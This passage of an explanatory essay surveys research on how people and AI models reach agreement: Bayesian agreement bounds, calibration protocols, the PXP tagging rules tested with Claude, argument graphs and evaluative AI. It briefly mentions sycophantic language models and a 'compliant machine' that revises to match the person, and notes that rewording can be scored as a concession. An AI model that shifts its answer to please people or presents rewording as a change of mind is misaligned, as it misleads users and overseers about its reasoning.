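or 12 chances in 19, about 63%. This is closer to the model's prediction because 4 to 1 in favour is stronger evidence than 7 to 3 against.

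Two messages are enough to reach agreement. The model outputs 80%. The officer works out that its evidence must be worth 4 to 1, multiplies that by their own 3/7 and answers 63%. The model can calculate the officer's 3/7 from that answer, and it also arrives at 63%. The officer's weight of advice is about 0.66.

If the officer had started at 70%, the odds would have come to 4 × 7/3, or a chance of about 90%. This is rightly higher than either prediction, because two independent pieces of evidence point the same way. An average can't be higher than both predictions, even a weighted average like the one Deliberative AI uses. But multiplying the odds assumes the evidence is independent, and would count the same evidence twice if the officer had merely read the same transcript.

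Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), points out that this is very unlike ordinary argument. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him her estimate is 90%. In an ordinary argument, she might hope to move him to 10 or 15%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, however, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. He may have evidence she lacks, but her 90% already accounts for what that evidence might be. By contrast, the typical participant who argued with Deliberative AI hardly changed their estimate.

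Aaronson suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest, rational people still disagree. He proved that they don't. For two Bayesians to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

1 ÷ (δε²)

messages. Coming within 25 percentage points three times out of four takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 10 points nine times out of ten takes at most 1,000. The bound is the same whether each side knows ten facts or ten million. It is also not very loose, since Aaronson constructs cases in which simply announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages.

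### A protocol for a doctor and a model

Nobody could carry out the calculations that Aumann's theorem assumes. With 10,000 yes-or-no facts about the world, a Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2 to the power of 10,000 combinations. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the perfect Bayesians with a doctor and a model who see a long series of patients and learn the truth about each one afterwards. For a patient who may have an infection, a conversation might go like this:

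1. The model predicts an 80% chance of infection. Any existing model will do, and its first prediction is the one it would have made anyway.
2. The doctor examines the patient and answers 30%. If the two figures were within a chosen tolerance, say 10 points, the conversation would stop here.
3. The model looks up earlier patients for whom the doctor gave an answer near 30% at this stage. If 45% of them had an infection, it now predicts about 45%.
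4. The doctor takes the new figure into account and answers again. The two continue until they are within the tolerance.
5. Once they learn whether the patient had an infection, both add the case to their records.

The doctor can also agree, or name a treatment instead of a number. In Collina and colleagues' algorithm, the model bases its later predictions only on its record of past conversations. It doesn't go back to the patient's data, so it mostly learns how much weight to give the doctor's responses.

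Both sides must satisfy *conversation calibration*, which requires each side's predictions to be calibrated separately for each prediction the other side might have just made. Among patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the model then said 45%, 45% must have an infection. Among those for whom the doctor said 70% and the model then said 45%, 45% must also have one. The doctor's predictions must likewise be calibrated given the model's previous one. In practice, the algorithm groups predictions into ranges, and the proofs allow for small errors.

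This condition is much weaker than Bayesian rationality. It concerns only the current prediction and the one just before it, so neither side has to draw the right conclusion from the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues prove that a Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, no matter how the other side behaves.

The condition also explains why disagreement is useful. Suppose the model gave each of 100 patients an 80% chance of infection, and the doctor then said 50%. If the doctor is conversation calibrated, 50 of them have an infection. Squared error is the square of the gap between a prediction and the outcome, counting an infection as 1 and no infection as 0. The model's total is 50 × 0.2² + 50 × 0.8² = 34, and the doctor's is 100 × 0.5² = 25. The drop of 9 equals the number of patients times the square of the disagreement, 100 × 0.3².

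That is no coincidence. Let *v′* be the earlier prediction, *v* the calibrated reply and *y* the outcome. Because the average of *y* is *v*,

average of (v′ − y)² = (v′ − v)² + average of (v − y)²

Whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous prediction by at least ε, the average squared error on those patients falls by at least ε². If a fraction δ of all conversations are still going, the average over all patients falls by at least δε². Squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such drops. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming that the parties are Bayesian.

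Calibration takes data, however. Collina and colleagues guarantee at most 2/(δε²) rounds once the series of patients is long enough, and the required length grows as 1/(δ³ε⁶). Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 262,000 patients for agreement within 25 points on three-quarters of patients, and a billion for agreement within 10 points on nine-tenths. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real pair might do far better, but they give little assurance to a doctor who sees a few thousand patients a year.

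Lower squared error doesn't always mean better decisions. A prediction that moves from 90% to 60% may be closer to the truth but still lead to the same treatment. The version in which both sides exchange recommended actions avoids this problem because its guarantee is about how useful the decisions are, and usefulness can mean being right. It is also faster, with a bound of about 1/(δε) rounds.

Even this isn't quite complementarity. The proofs compare the final answer with the model's first prediction and the doctor's first reply, but the doctor gives that reply after seeing the model's prediction. If the prediction misled the doctor, they could improve during the conversation and still end up worse than if they had worked alone.

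### Combining predictions without a conversation

Even if predictions carry this much information, it is riskier than it looks for a hospital or university to collect one from each side and combine them with a formula. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated predictions into a yes or a no. They prove that if a rule is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, whatever the cases are like, it must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

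Their method of proof, applied to predictions of 80% and 30%, produces the following 76 applicants.

| Model's prediction | Officer's prediction | Applicants | How many finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 28 | 28 |
| 100% | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 80% | 7 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 28 | 28 |
| 30% | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Both sides are perfectly calibrated. The model gives 35 applicants an 80% chance of finishing, and 28 of them finish. It gives another 10 a 30% chance, and 3 of them finish. The officer's record is identical. If predictions above 50% count as a yes, each side is correct for 66 of the 76 applicants.

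Averaging their predictions gives the right answer for only 62 applicants. When one side says 80% and the other 30%, the average is 55%, but none of those 14 applicants finish. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in these cases, and both this method and siding with whoever is more confident lead to the same mistakes as averaging. From calibration, the officer can learn how often applicants rated at 80% finish, but not how often they finish when the other side has said 30%.

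The multiplication worked earlier because the two pieces of evidence were independent. Independence is one of two ways around the problem that Peng and colleagues identify. The other is to learn from past cases how outcomes relate to the combination of both sides' predictions, which conversation calibration requires. An officer who had kept track of applicants like the 14 would respond to the model's 80% with a prediction close to zero.

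A formula fitted to past records can combine a person's and a model's predictions without any discussion, but sometimes their first predictions don't contain enough information for any formula to do this well. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which linear formulas make the best possible prediction from each side's evidence and from all the evidence together. Even then, no way of combining the two separate predictions matches the prediction from all the evidence. To match it, the two sides have to go back to their evidence after hearing each other.

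The theorem applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. Under squared error, a plain average of the two predictions is never worse than the worse one. The exception for certainty also suggests a workable division of labour, in which one side makes all the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But being 95% sure doesn't count as certain, because that 95% may no longer be accurate once the other side's prediction is known.

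### When both sides agree too soon

The two sides can also agree before either has learned anything from the other. Suppose an applicant could join one of two labs. The officer knows which lab has an opening, and the model has data showing which lab suits the applicant. The university will admit the applicant if these are the same lab and reject them otherwise. Each side thinks a match is as likely as a mismatch, so both predict a 50% chance of admission. They agree at once and the conversation ends, although they could be certain of the outcome if they combined what they know.

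In the abstract version, each side holds one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the outcome is whether the bits differ. All of Aumann's assumptions hold and both sides are perfectly calibrated, but their agreement is uninformative.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is worth less once you have the other, as with two exams in the same subject, and *complements* if each is worth more. The two bits are complements, because learning one alone doesn't reduce the expected squared error, but learning it when you already have the other reduces the error from 0.25 to zero. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the evidence consists of substitutes, and remains so whatever the conversation reveals, two Bayesians who nearly agree are also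 close to the answer they would reach by sharing all their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that under this condition their agreement lasts. In the lab example, the agreement would end at the first mention of the opening.

*Collaborative Prediction* offers a guarantee that requires no such assumption about the evidence, but its conditions are stricter than conversation calibration. In every round, each side must predict at least as well as any linear formula using its own evidence, and must do so separately for each pair of figures the two have just exchanged. After enough rounds and cases, the final predictions are then about as accurate as the best linear formula using *both* sides' evidence. For the two bits, though, the best linear formula also gives 50% every time, so the guarantee holds but doesn't ensure any improvement.

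A rationale would solve the problem immediately. If the officer mentions that the opening is in the robotics lab, the model can compare this with its own information and give a definite answer. A prediction conveys how strongly evidence points in some direction, but the officer's evidence doesn't point in any direction until somebody combines it with the model's, so the officer has to state the fact itself. Protocols that transmit explanations along with predictions are one way to do this, but a system that discusses reasons only after a disagreement wouldn't help here.

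Predictions can sometimes carry complementary evidence if the first piece means something by itself. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a chain of facts like this one, where the chance starts at 50%:

- The first fact, which the model has, adds or subtracts 20 points.
- The second, which the officer has, determines whether another 15 points go in the same direction or the opposite one.
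- The third, which the model has, determines whether a final 10 points go the same way as those 15 or reverse again.

Suppose the first fact is favourable, the second reverses the direction and the third doesn't. The model predicts 70%, from which the officer can infer that the first fact was favourable. The officer subtracts 15 points and answers 55%. The model can then infer the second fact, so it subtracts another 10 points and reaches 45%, the correct figure given all three facts.

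Now suppose they can exchange only "yes" and "no". The model's estimate is 70%, so it outputs yes. The officer's estimate is 55%, so the officer also says yes. The officer would have given the same answer at 85%, so the model gets no new information and outputs yes again. Across all the combinations of facts, this exchange ends with the wrong answer a quarter of the time. An "accept" button also discards the officer's probability estimate.

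### Whether people and models can do this

The mathematics assumes that a right answer exists and that both sides want to find it, so it doesn't cover choices such as between a promotion and family time. It is also hard to apply to university admissions, because the records need to include outcomes for rejected applicants, and a university doesn't find out whether they would have finished their degrees.

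*Tractable Agreement Protocols* contains proofs and algorithms but no experiment with people. Its argument about squared error applies to each message separately, so if the model is conversation calibrated and the doctor isn't, the model's replies still improve on the doctor's latest predictions on average. The model can even correct for a doctor who always exaggerates, because it has records of what usually happens after that doctor says "30%". But the doctor's next reply can undo the gain, and if the doctor never changes their prediction, the two may never agree. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) makes no assumption about how the person updates. The person and the AI exchange messages and sets of candidate answers, and the algorithm controls only the AI's sets.

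Software can enforce calibration on a model's numerical predictions, but a language model without that enforcement is less dependable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that among models not yet trained as assistants, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with Bayes' rule. But in courtroom simulations in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the order of the evidence affected models' verdicts even when they were instructed to update like a Bayesian. Language models can also be sycophantic, which is a separate problem.

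Shi and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using pairs of language-model agents and no people. Each agent saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze, and the two took turns sending messages about the next move. When the agents sent probabilities instead of naming a single move, three of the four models did about the same or worse, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better.

To put conversation calibration into practice, the researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability based on the previous message. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities had at least twice the success rate of the uncorrected ones for every model. Part of this gain had little to do with the conversation, because the right move was down or to the right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for "up" or "left" with an even split between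 "down" and "right" worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better.

Shi and colleagues also let two of the models share their full responses, including their reasoning. By the logic of the two-bit example, this should have helped most, since each agent had exactly the map cells the other lacked. Success stayed close to zero for both models, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Stating the evidence settles the matter only if the other side can find it in the message and use it. These models mostly couldn't do that, though they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

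## The case for exchanging explanations under fixed rules

Some of the people who argued with Deliberative AI couldn't tell why or how its opinion was changing. Changes of position are hard to see in ordinary conversation. If a model replies that an objection is fair but the grades still look good, the reply may be a concession, a rejection or just politeness. Some researchers therefore want fixed rules that require every message to state whether its sender has changed position. A hospital or university could then check who changed position and after which objection. Rules can also determine when the discussion ends. Mirsky and colleagues complain that a set number of debate rounds gives no principled way to tell whether a conversation has achieved its purpose.

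### Four tags

Baskar and colleagues designed a set of rules called PXP for any two parties that can make predictions and explain them. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The sender chooses the tag by comparing the other party's last message with its own position.

| Do the predictions match? | Do the explanations agree? | Does the sender change position? | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
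| Yes | Yes | No need | Ratify |
| Only one of the two agrees | | Yes | Revise |
| Only one of the two agrees | | No | Refute |
| No | No | No | Reject |

These are the same four combinations of agreement as in the admissions examples, but here each one determines the sender's next move. Mestha and colleagues built a working version for language models that doesn't allow rejections in the first few messages. During those messages, a sender who disagrees on both counts has to refute or revise. The session ends when both sides' latest tags are "ratify", when either side rejects, or after ten messages.

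Baskar and colleagues re-examine a study in which a radiologist assessed a system's explanations for 30 chest X-rays of possible Covid patients. In the example below, the model's explanation and the radiologist's objection come from that study. The rest of the exchange is invented because the study's system couldn't take replies.

1. The model predicts "not Covid". Its explanation is that the heart is probably enlarged, while cloudy areas in the lungs, emphysema, a collapsed lung and scarring are all unlikely. This opening message has no tag that counts.
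2. The radiologist objects that the explanation leaves out a cloudy area in the right upper lobe, which is consistent with Covid. Suppose the radiologist's own prediction is "Covid". The two sides now disagree about everything, but it is too early to reject, so the tag is "refute".
3. The model re-examines the image, changes its prediction to "Covid" and cites the cloudy area. The tag is "revise".
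4. The radiologist now agrees with both the prediction and the explanation, and ratifies.
5. The model ratifies too, and the session ends.

If the model's second message had just repeated its first, the tag would have been "refute", and anyone reading the record could see that the model hadn't changed its position. In the original study, Baskar and colleagues count 17 of the radiologist's 30 responses as ratifying, 11 as refuting and 2 as rejecting.

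### What the tags are meant to measure

The tags also give a definition of when an exchange is *intelligible* to one of the parties, based only on the tags that party sends:

- *One-way intelligible* for a party: it sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never a "reject".
- *Two-way intelligible*: this holds for both parties.
- *Strongly intelligible* for a party: every tag it sends is "ratify" or "revise".
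- *Ultra-strongly intelligible* for a party: the same, with at least one "revise".

In the X-ray session, the radiologist sent "refute" and "ratify", so the session was one-way intelligible for the radiologist but not strongly intelligible. The model sent "revise" and "ratify", so the session was ultra-strong for the model. The terms "strong" and "ultra-strong" come from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 called machine learning "strong" if a system could communicate what it had learned and "ultra-strong" if it could also teach a person to do better. A session that is ultra-strong for the human is therefore supposed to be one where the person learned something from the model.

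These definitions measure agreement more than understanding. A radiologist who follows an explanation perfectly and rightly refutes it every time fails the one-way test. Baskar and colleagues accept this because a lone "refute" could also come from someone who couldn't follow the explanation. They also describe a "compliant machine" that revises to match whatever the person thinks, yet its sessions count as two-way intelligible. The tags would be the same whether the model found the cloudy area or just changed its answer to match the radiologist's.

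### Tests with Claude and two chemists

Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, on two tasks. The first was to diagnose 20 X-rays, four for each of five conditions such as pneumonia. A database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports served as the human side, and the researchers repeated the test five times. The second task was to plan the synthesis of 20 small drug molecules. Two chemists, one with graduate training and one with doctoral training, each did this with Claude. The researchers also did one controlled run of this task. The paper describes the human side of that run as a database in one place and as a chemist who co-wrote the paper in another.

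| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays (median of 5 runs) | Drugs, controlled run | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Strong for Claude | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for Claude | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The high two-way figures are less impressive than they look, because a session needs only one "ratify" or "revise" from each side and no rejections. The lower rows are more informative. In every session that was strong for the human side, both sides agreed immediately. In most of the others, Claude revised its position. Chemist 1, for example, had 12 immediate agreements and 8 sessions in which Claude revised. Chemist 1 knew less chemistry than chemist 2 but had more intelligible sessions. Mestha and colleagues attribute this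 to chance, because Claude can propose very different plans for the same molecule.

No session was ultra-strong for the human side. For the X-rays, this was certain in advance because the database's answers count as correct and can't change. The X-ray result is therefore not evidence about whether a radiologist would learn from Claude.

The chemists could revise, so their zeros are informative, but only slightly. A session is ultra-strong only if the person never refutes. If a chemist objected to Claude's plan, got a good answer and changed their mind, they would have sent "refute" and then "revise", and the session would not count even though the argument had succeeded. The tags can also miss a change of mind caused by Claude's first message. Claude always went first, so a chemist who was convinced by its plan would send "ratify", as would a chemist who already had the same plan in mind.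 Recording each chemist's judgement before they saw Claude's plan would distinguish the two cases.

In the controlled runs, Claude revised only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance on test cases rose with session length. The chemists' sessions had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues found that a session could then count as intelligible for Claude even if Claude performed no better. Even the controlled improvement isn't a gain in joint accuracy, because the database had the right diagnosis from the beginning and relying on it alone would have scored 100%.

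PEIRS, a much older system, offers better evidence that this kind of exchange can be useful. Baskar and colleagues use it as a case study. It interpreted laboratory results in a hospital in the early 1990s and displayed the rules behind each interpretation. A pathologist with no programming experience corrected the ones that were wrong, and the system then had to revise its rules to fit. In about 120 working days it grew from roughly 200 rules to 950, and it got both the interpretation and the explanation right about 92% of the time while handling around 500 reports a day. Unlike Deliberative AI, PEIRS kept its corrections for later cases, although only the machine learned from the exchange.

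### Arguing with graphs

In PXP, each side agrees or disagrees with the other's explanation as a whole. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) divides explanations into separate arguments. The person and the machine each have a private graph of arguments that support or attack one another and directly or indirectly affect the claim in dispute. Each argument starts with a score from 0 to 1 for how convincing its holder finds it before considering the others. The two sides take turns adding arguments to a shared graph until their verdicts match or they give up.

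Here is one of Rago and colleagues' examples, with their numbers and an invented admissions story. The claim is that the university should admit the applicant, and a final score above 0.5 means "admit".

| Argument | What it does | Model's starting score | Officer's starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the applicant | The claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The grades are weak | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
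| The letters are strong | Supports the claim | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The GPA is below average for this pool | Supports "the grades are weak" | 0.6 | Unknown |
| The college marks harshly | Attacks "the grades are weak" | Unknown | 0.6 |
| The referee worked closely with the applicant | Supports "the letters are strong" | Unknown | 0.5 |

An argument's final score depends on the difference in strength between the arguments for it and the arguments against it. The score moves by that fraction of the distance to 1 if the supporting arguments are stronger, or to 0 if the opposing ones are.

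For the model, the GPA raises "the grades are weak" from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, while "the letters are strong" stays at 0.4. The attack on the claim exceeds the support by 0.52, so the claim's score falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.336, a rejection. For the officer, harsh marking lowers "the grades are weak" from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, and the referee raises "the letters are strong" from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The support exceeds the attack by 0.28, so the claim's score rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.712, an offer.

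The officer and the model begin with the two arguments they both know, which changes nothing. The model then adds the below-average GPA. The officer gives this argument a low starting score of 0.2, which lowers the officer's score for the claim to 0.648. A starting score of 1 would have lowered it to 0.432, and the dispute would have ended in a rejection.

The officer has two arguments left, and finds the one about harsh marking (0.6) more convincing than the one about the referee (0.5). But even if the model accepts the harsh marking argument at 0.6, it only cancels out the GPA argument, and the model's score for the claim rises to 0.42, which is still a rejection. If the officer mentions the referee instead and the model accepts that at 0.5, the score rises to 0.546, so the verdicts match and the exchange ends.

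Anyone can recalculate these steps and see which argument changed the verdict. This is much harder with a chat log. But matching verdicts can still be wrong. The exchange ended before the officer mentioned harsh marking, although it is relevant to the applicant. The officer's best strategy was to choose the argument that would move the model furthest, which works just as well for someone who is wrong.

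Rago and colleagues didn't test this with people. They ran 1,000 simulated exchanges for each set of conditions, using random graphs of 15 arguments per side. In one test, the machine put forward up to four arguments and the simulated person only listened. The verdicts ended up matching 13.9% of the time. To simulate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the starting score the person gave each new argument:

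| Amount subtracted | Verdicts that ended up matching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 11.2% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 5.3% |

The direction of the result is unsurprising given the simulation's assumption that biased people find new arguments less convincing. The amount subtracted for this bias could equally represent a general distrust of machines.

When both sides argued, how often they agreed depended heavily on the starting score the machine gave the person's new arguments. Their verdicts matched 18.8% of the time when that score was 0 and 55.5% when it was 1. All the extra agreement came from the machine adopting the person's original verdict, which prevailed in about 4% of exchanges at a score of 0 and 44% at a score of 1. The graphs were random, so there was no right answer, and the simulation can't show whether any of this agreement was an improvement.

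### Decisions that people can contest

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a different case for such structures, based on the interests of people affected by automated decisions. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some of these decisions, but a decision is hard to contest without knowing how the system reached it. Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system has to explain its decisions, let people object with reasons, respond to those reasons and change when an objection succeeds.

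In their example, a bank's model lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. A chart of each factor's contribution, like the one in the admissions experiment, could show an applicant that career breaks counted against them, but not the rule connecting breaks to continuous employment. An applicant who can see the rule can object that it penalises people who take parental leave, and the bank can add an exception that also covers future applicants who have taken it.

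This is a good argument for showing people rules they can challenge. It's less clear that the rules have to be argument graphs, since PEIRS let pathologists contest and correct its reasoning with an ordinary list of rules. Leofante and colleagues offer no experiment, and their bank's model already consists of rules. With a neural network, somebody first has to translate its workings into arguments, and an applicant might successfully contest a translation that doesn't reflect what the network does. Leofante and colleagues also note that research on contestability rarely considers machines contesting people's assumptions, which human-AI deliberation needs too.

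Language models make this more practical because they can extract arguments from ordinary text and state the results in words. Mirsky and colleagues cite recent systems that do this to check claims and make forecasts. They warn that any formal guarantee from such systems depends on whether the extracted arguments are accurate and complete, and they recommend letting users correct the premises and the links between them. They also caution that simulated partners can't replace evidence from people about learning, trust or autonomy.

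### Deciding whether two explanations agree

The rules make concessions visible only if there is a reliable way to tell whether two explanations agree. Mestha and colleagues check whether the diagnoses are identical. For explanations, they ask a second language model whether the two reports are consistent, and limit its answer to ten tokens, enough for a yes or a no.

An earlier version of their paper describes an X-ray session where this went wrong. Both sides had the same diagnosis. The database's side refuted the model's explanation, the model refuted in return, and the database's side then ratified, even though the database hadn't changed and the model had only reworded its explanation slightly. The checking model had given a different answer the second time, which Mestha and colleagues say can happen even with its randomness setting at zero. Anyone reading the tags would mistake this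 for a concession.

The same check helps determine whether the model has changed its own explanation, so rewording alone could count as a "revise". This might explain some of the 15 X-ray sessions in which Claude appeared to give way. The earlier version of the paper reported no such sessions, so the count seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

Baskar and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming that both sides use the same test of agreement. They prove, for instance, that if one side already has a confirmed answer and the two reach full agreement, both end up with that answer. This proof doesn't cover percentages that count as matching when they fall within a tolerance, for the reason shown in the 10-point example. Rago and colleagues likewise assume that both sides agree on which arguments attack or support which. An officer and a model could easily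 disagree about whether harsh marking excuses weak grades, and the graph can't represent that dispute.

Researchers could evaluate the checking model by having several radiologists judge the same pairs of reports, much as Ma and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores for arguments with their own. Or people could choose the tags themselves, as the chemists did. That removes the checking model from their side of the exchange, but it relies on radiologists being willing to click "revise" when they have just changed their minds.

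## The case for an AI that challenges instead of recommending

In every arrangement described so far, the model shows the person its own prediction. Some researchers think this is a mistake and would rather have the model test the person's reasoning without giving its own answer.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, presents the idea through two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, confident or not, and then explains it. Prudence asks what you're thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though the names probably influenced the vote.

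Miller complains that AI decision support usually resembles Bluster. It gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so someone with a different idea gets no help in testing it. Miller argues that experts form a hunch and then look for evidence for and against it. He cites a 2003 study in which the trainee anaesthetists who did best jumped to a diagnosis and then tried to disprove it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

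### Three responses to one judgement

In this example, the officer puts an applicant at 42%, mainly because of the grades. An AI designed as a *devil's advocate* argues against whatever answer the officer favours. An AI could also be designed to ask questions, or to set out the evidence for and against each option. The responses below are invented.

| Design | If the officer leans towards rejecting | If the officer leans towards admitting |
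|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Argues for admission: 80% of applicants have a lower GPA, and the letters are good | Argues for rejection: the statement is thin and the college may mark generously |
| Questions | Asks whether generous marking would explain this applicant's rank within the college | Asks whether good grades in taught courses show an ability to do research |
| Evidence for each option | Lists grades and letters in favour of admission, and the statement against | Lists exactly the same things |

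The advocate's position depends entirely on the officer's, while the evidence stays the same whatever the officer thinks. Questions fall somewhere in between, because they don't state a position but can be chosen to make the preferred answer obvious.

Designers can also limit what an AI opponent may argue about. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a language model to make the case for a rival to the group's favourite applicant, but forbids it to invent facts or suggest which attributes matter more. The group therefore still decides how much grades, for example, should count.

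### Evidence for and against each option

Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*. One example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then see the same kind of list for melanoma. Highlighting three diagnoses is still a mild recommendation, and a doctor in a hurry may never select the other four.

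Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using *weight of evidence*, which measures how much more common a feature is when an option is true than when it's false:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the option is true ÷ chance of the feature if it is false)

Suppose that 30% of admitted applicants had grades this good, compared with 15% of rejected ones. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is +0.69. Letters this strong were 1.25 times as common among admitted applicants, which adds +0.22, and a statement this thin was half as common, which adds −0.69. The total is +0.22. If admission and rejection started out equally likely, the odds of admission are now 1.25 to 1, or 56%. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

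The officer doesn't have to accept the total. If the college marks generously, the officer can disregard the grades, which leaves a total of −0.47, or a probability of about 38%. Le and colleagues let people make such adjustments by weighting each feature by its importance.

In a test of the display, 302 people each judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price the evidence supported. The third group saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

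| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the prediction accounts for the whole drop in over-reliance, since over-reliance was almost the same in the two groups that didn't see it. Showing evidence for every price restored most of the benefit of good advice that was lost when the prediction was hidden.

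The Brier score is the average squared error of people's confidence in their answers. It was significantly better with evidence for all prices, but all three groups still did worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by claiming 50% confidence in every answer.

Le and colleagues also chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that weakens its influence. If the error rates in the table stayed the same with a better model, showing the prediction would work better than showing all the evidence once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. That estimate favours showing the evidence, because it assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price instead.

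People can sometimes infer a model's prediction even when it is hidden. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and the evidence for "high" was strongly negative, so anyone could work out that the model would have recommended "medium". Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, including people with no AI.

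The amount of evidence people wanted before accepting a theme did differ. Benk and Miller measure this with a threshold, where 0 means people lean towards neither yes nor no and higher numbers mean they are more reluctant to say yes. The baseline was 1.16. Recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation left it close to the level of unaided people. For example, if someone spots 30% of real themes and wrongly accepts 4% of false ones, a drop of 0.34 would raise those figures to about 43% and 8%, with no change in their ability to tell real themes from false ones.

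Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It would be worrying in their example, where a forensic analyst is deciding whether to name a suspect. But people working unaided were already very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. In cancer screening, finding 43% of cases instead of 30% might well be worth the extra false alarms.

Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, and admits that it probably won't reduce mental effort. People who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

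### Turning explanations into questions

An explanation gives a person the reasoning already done. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested whether people reason better if they have to finish it themselves. Consider the claim that crime rose after a mayor took office, so the mayor caused it. An ordinary explanation would point out that one event following another doesn't prove a cause. The question version would ask whether it does, and leave the reader to answer. (The example is invented.)

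Just over 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got questions, some got ordinary explanations and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either other group. The study measured accuracy, which here is quite close to quality of reasoning because the task was to judge the logic.

However, the AI in this experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show that questions protect people from a mistaken AI. A pointed question about a sound argument could easily make someone doubt it. The readers also had everything they needed in the statement, whereas an officer asked whether a college marks generously may have no way to find out.

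### Opposing the group or opposing the AI

Groups have used human devil's advocates for decades, but the role is unpleasant, and people often argue badly for things they don't believe. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 in the role. Its 350 participants, who started in groups of three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made an initial judgement and saw a prediction from a separate AI called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case by text, and the majority of members' final answers became the group's decision.

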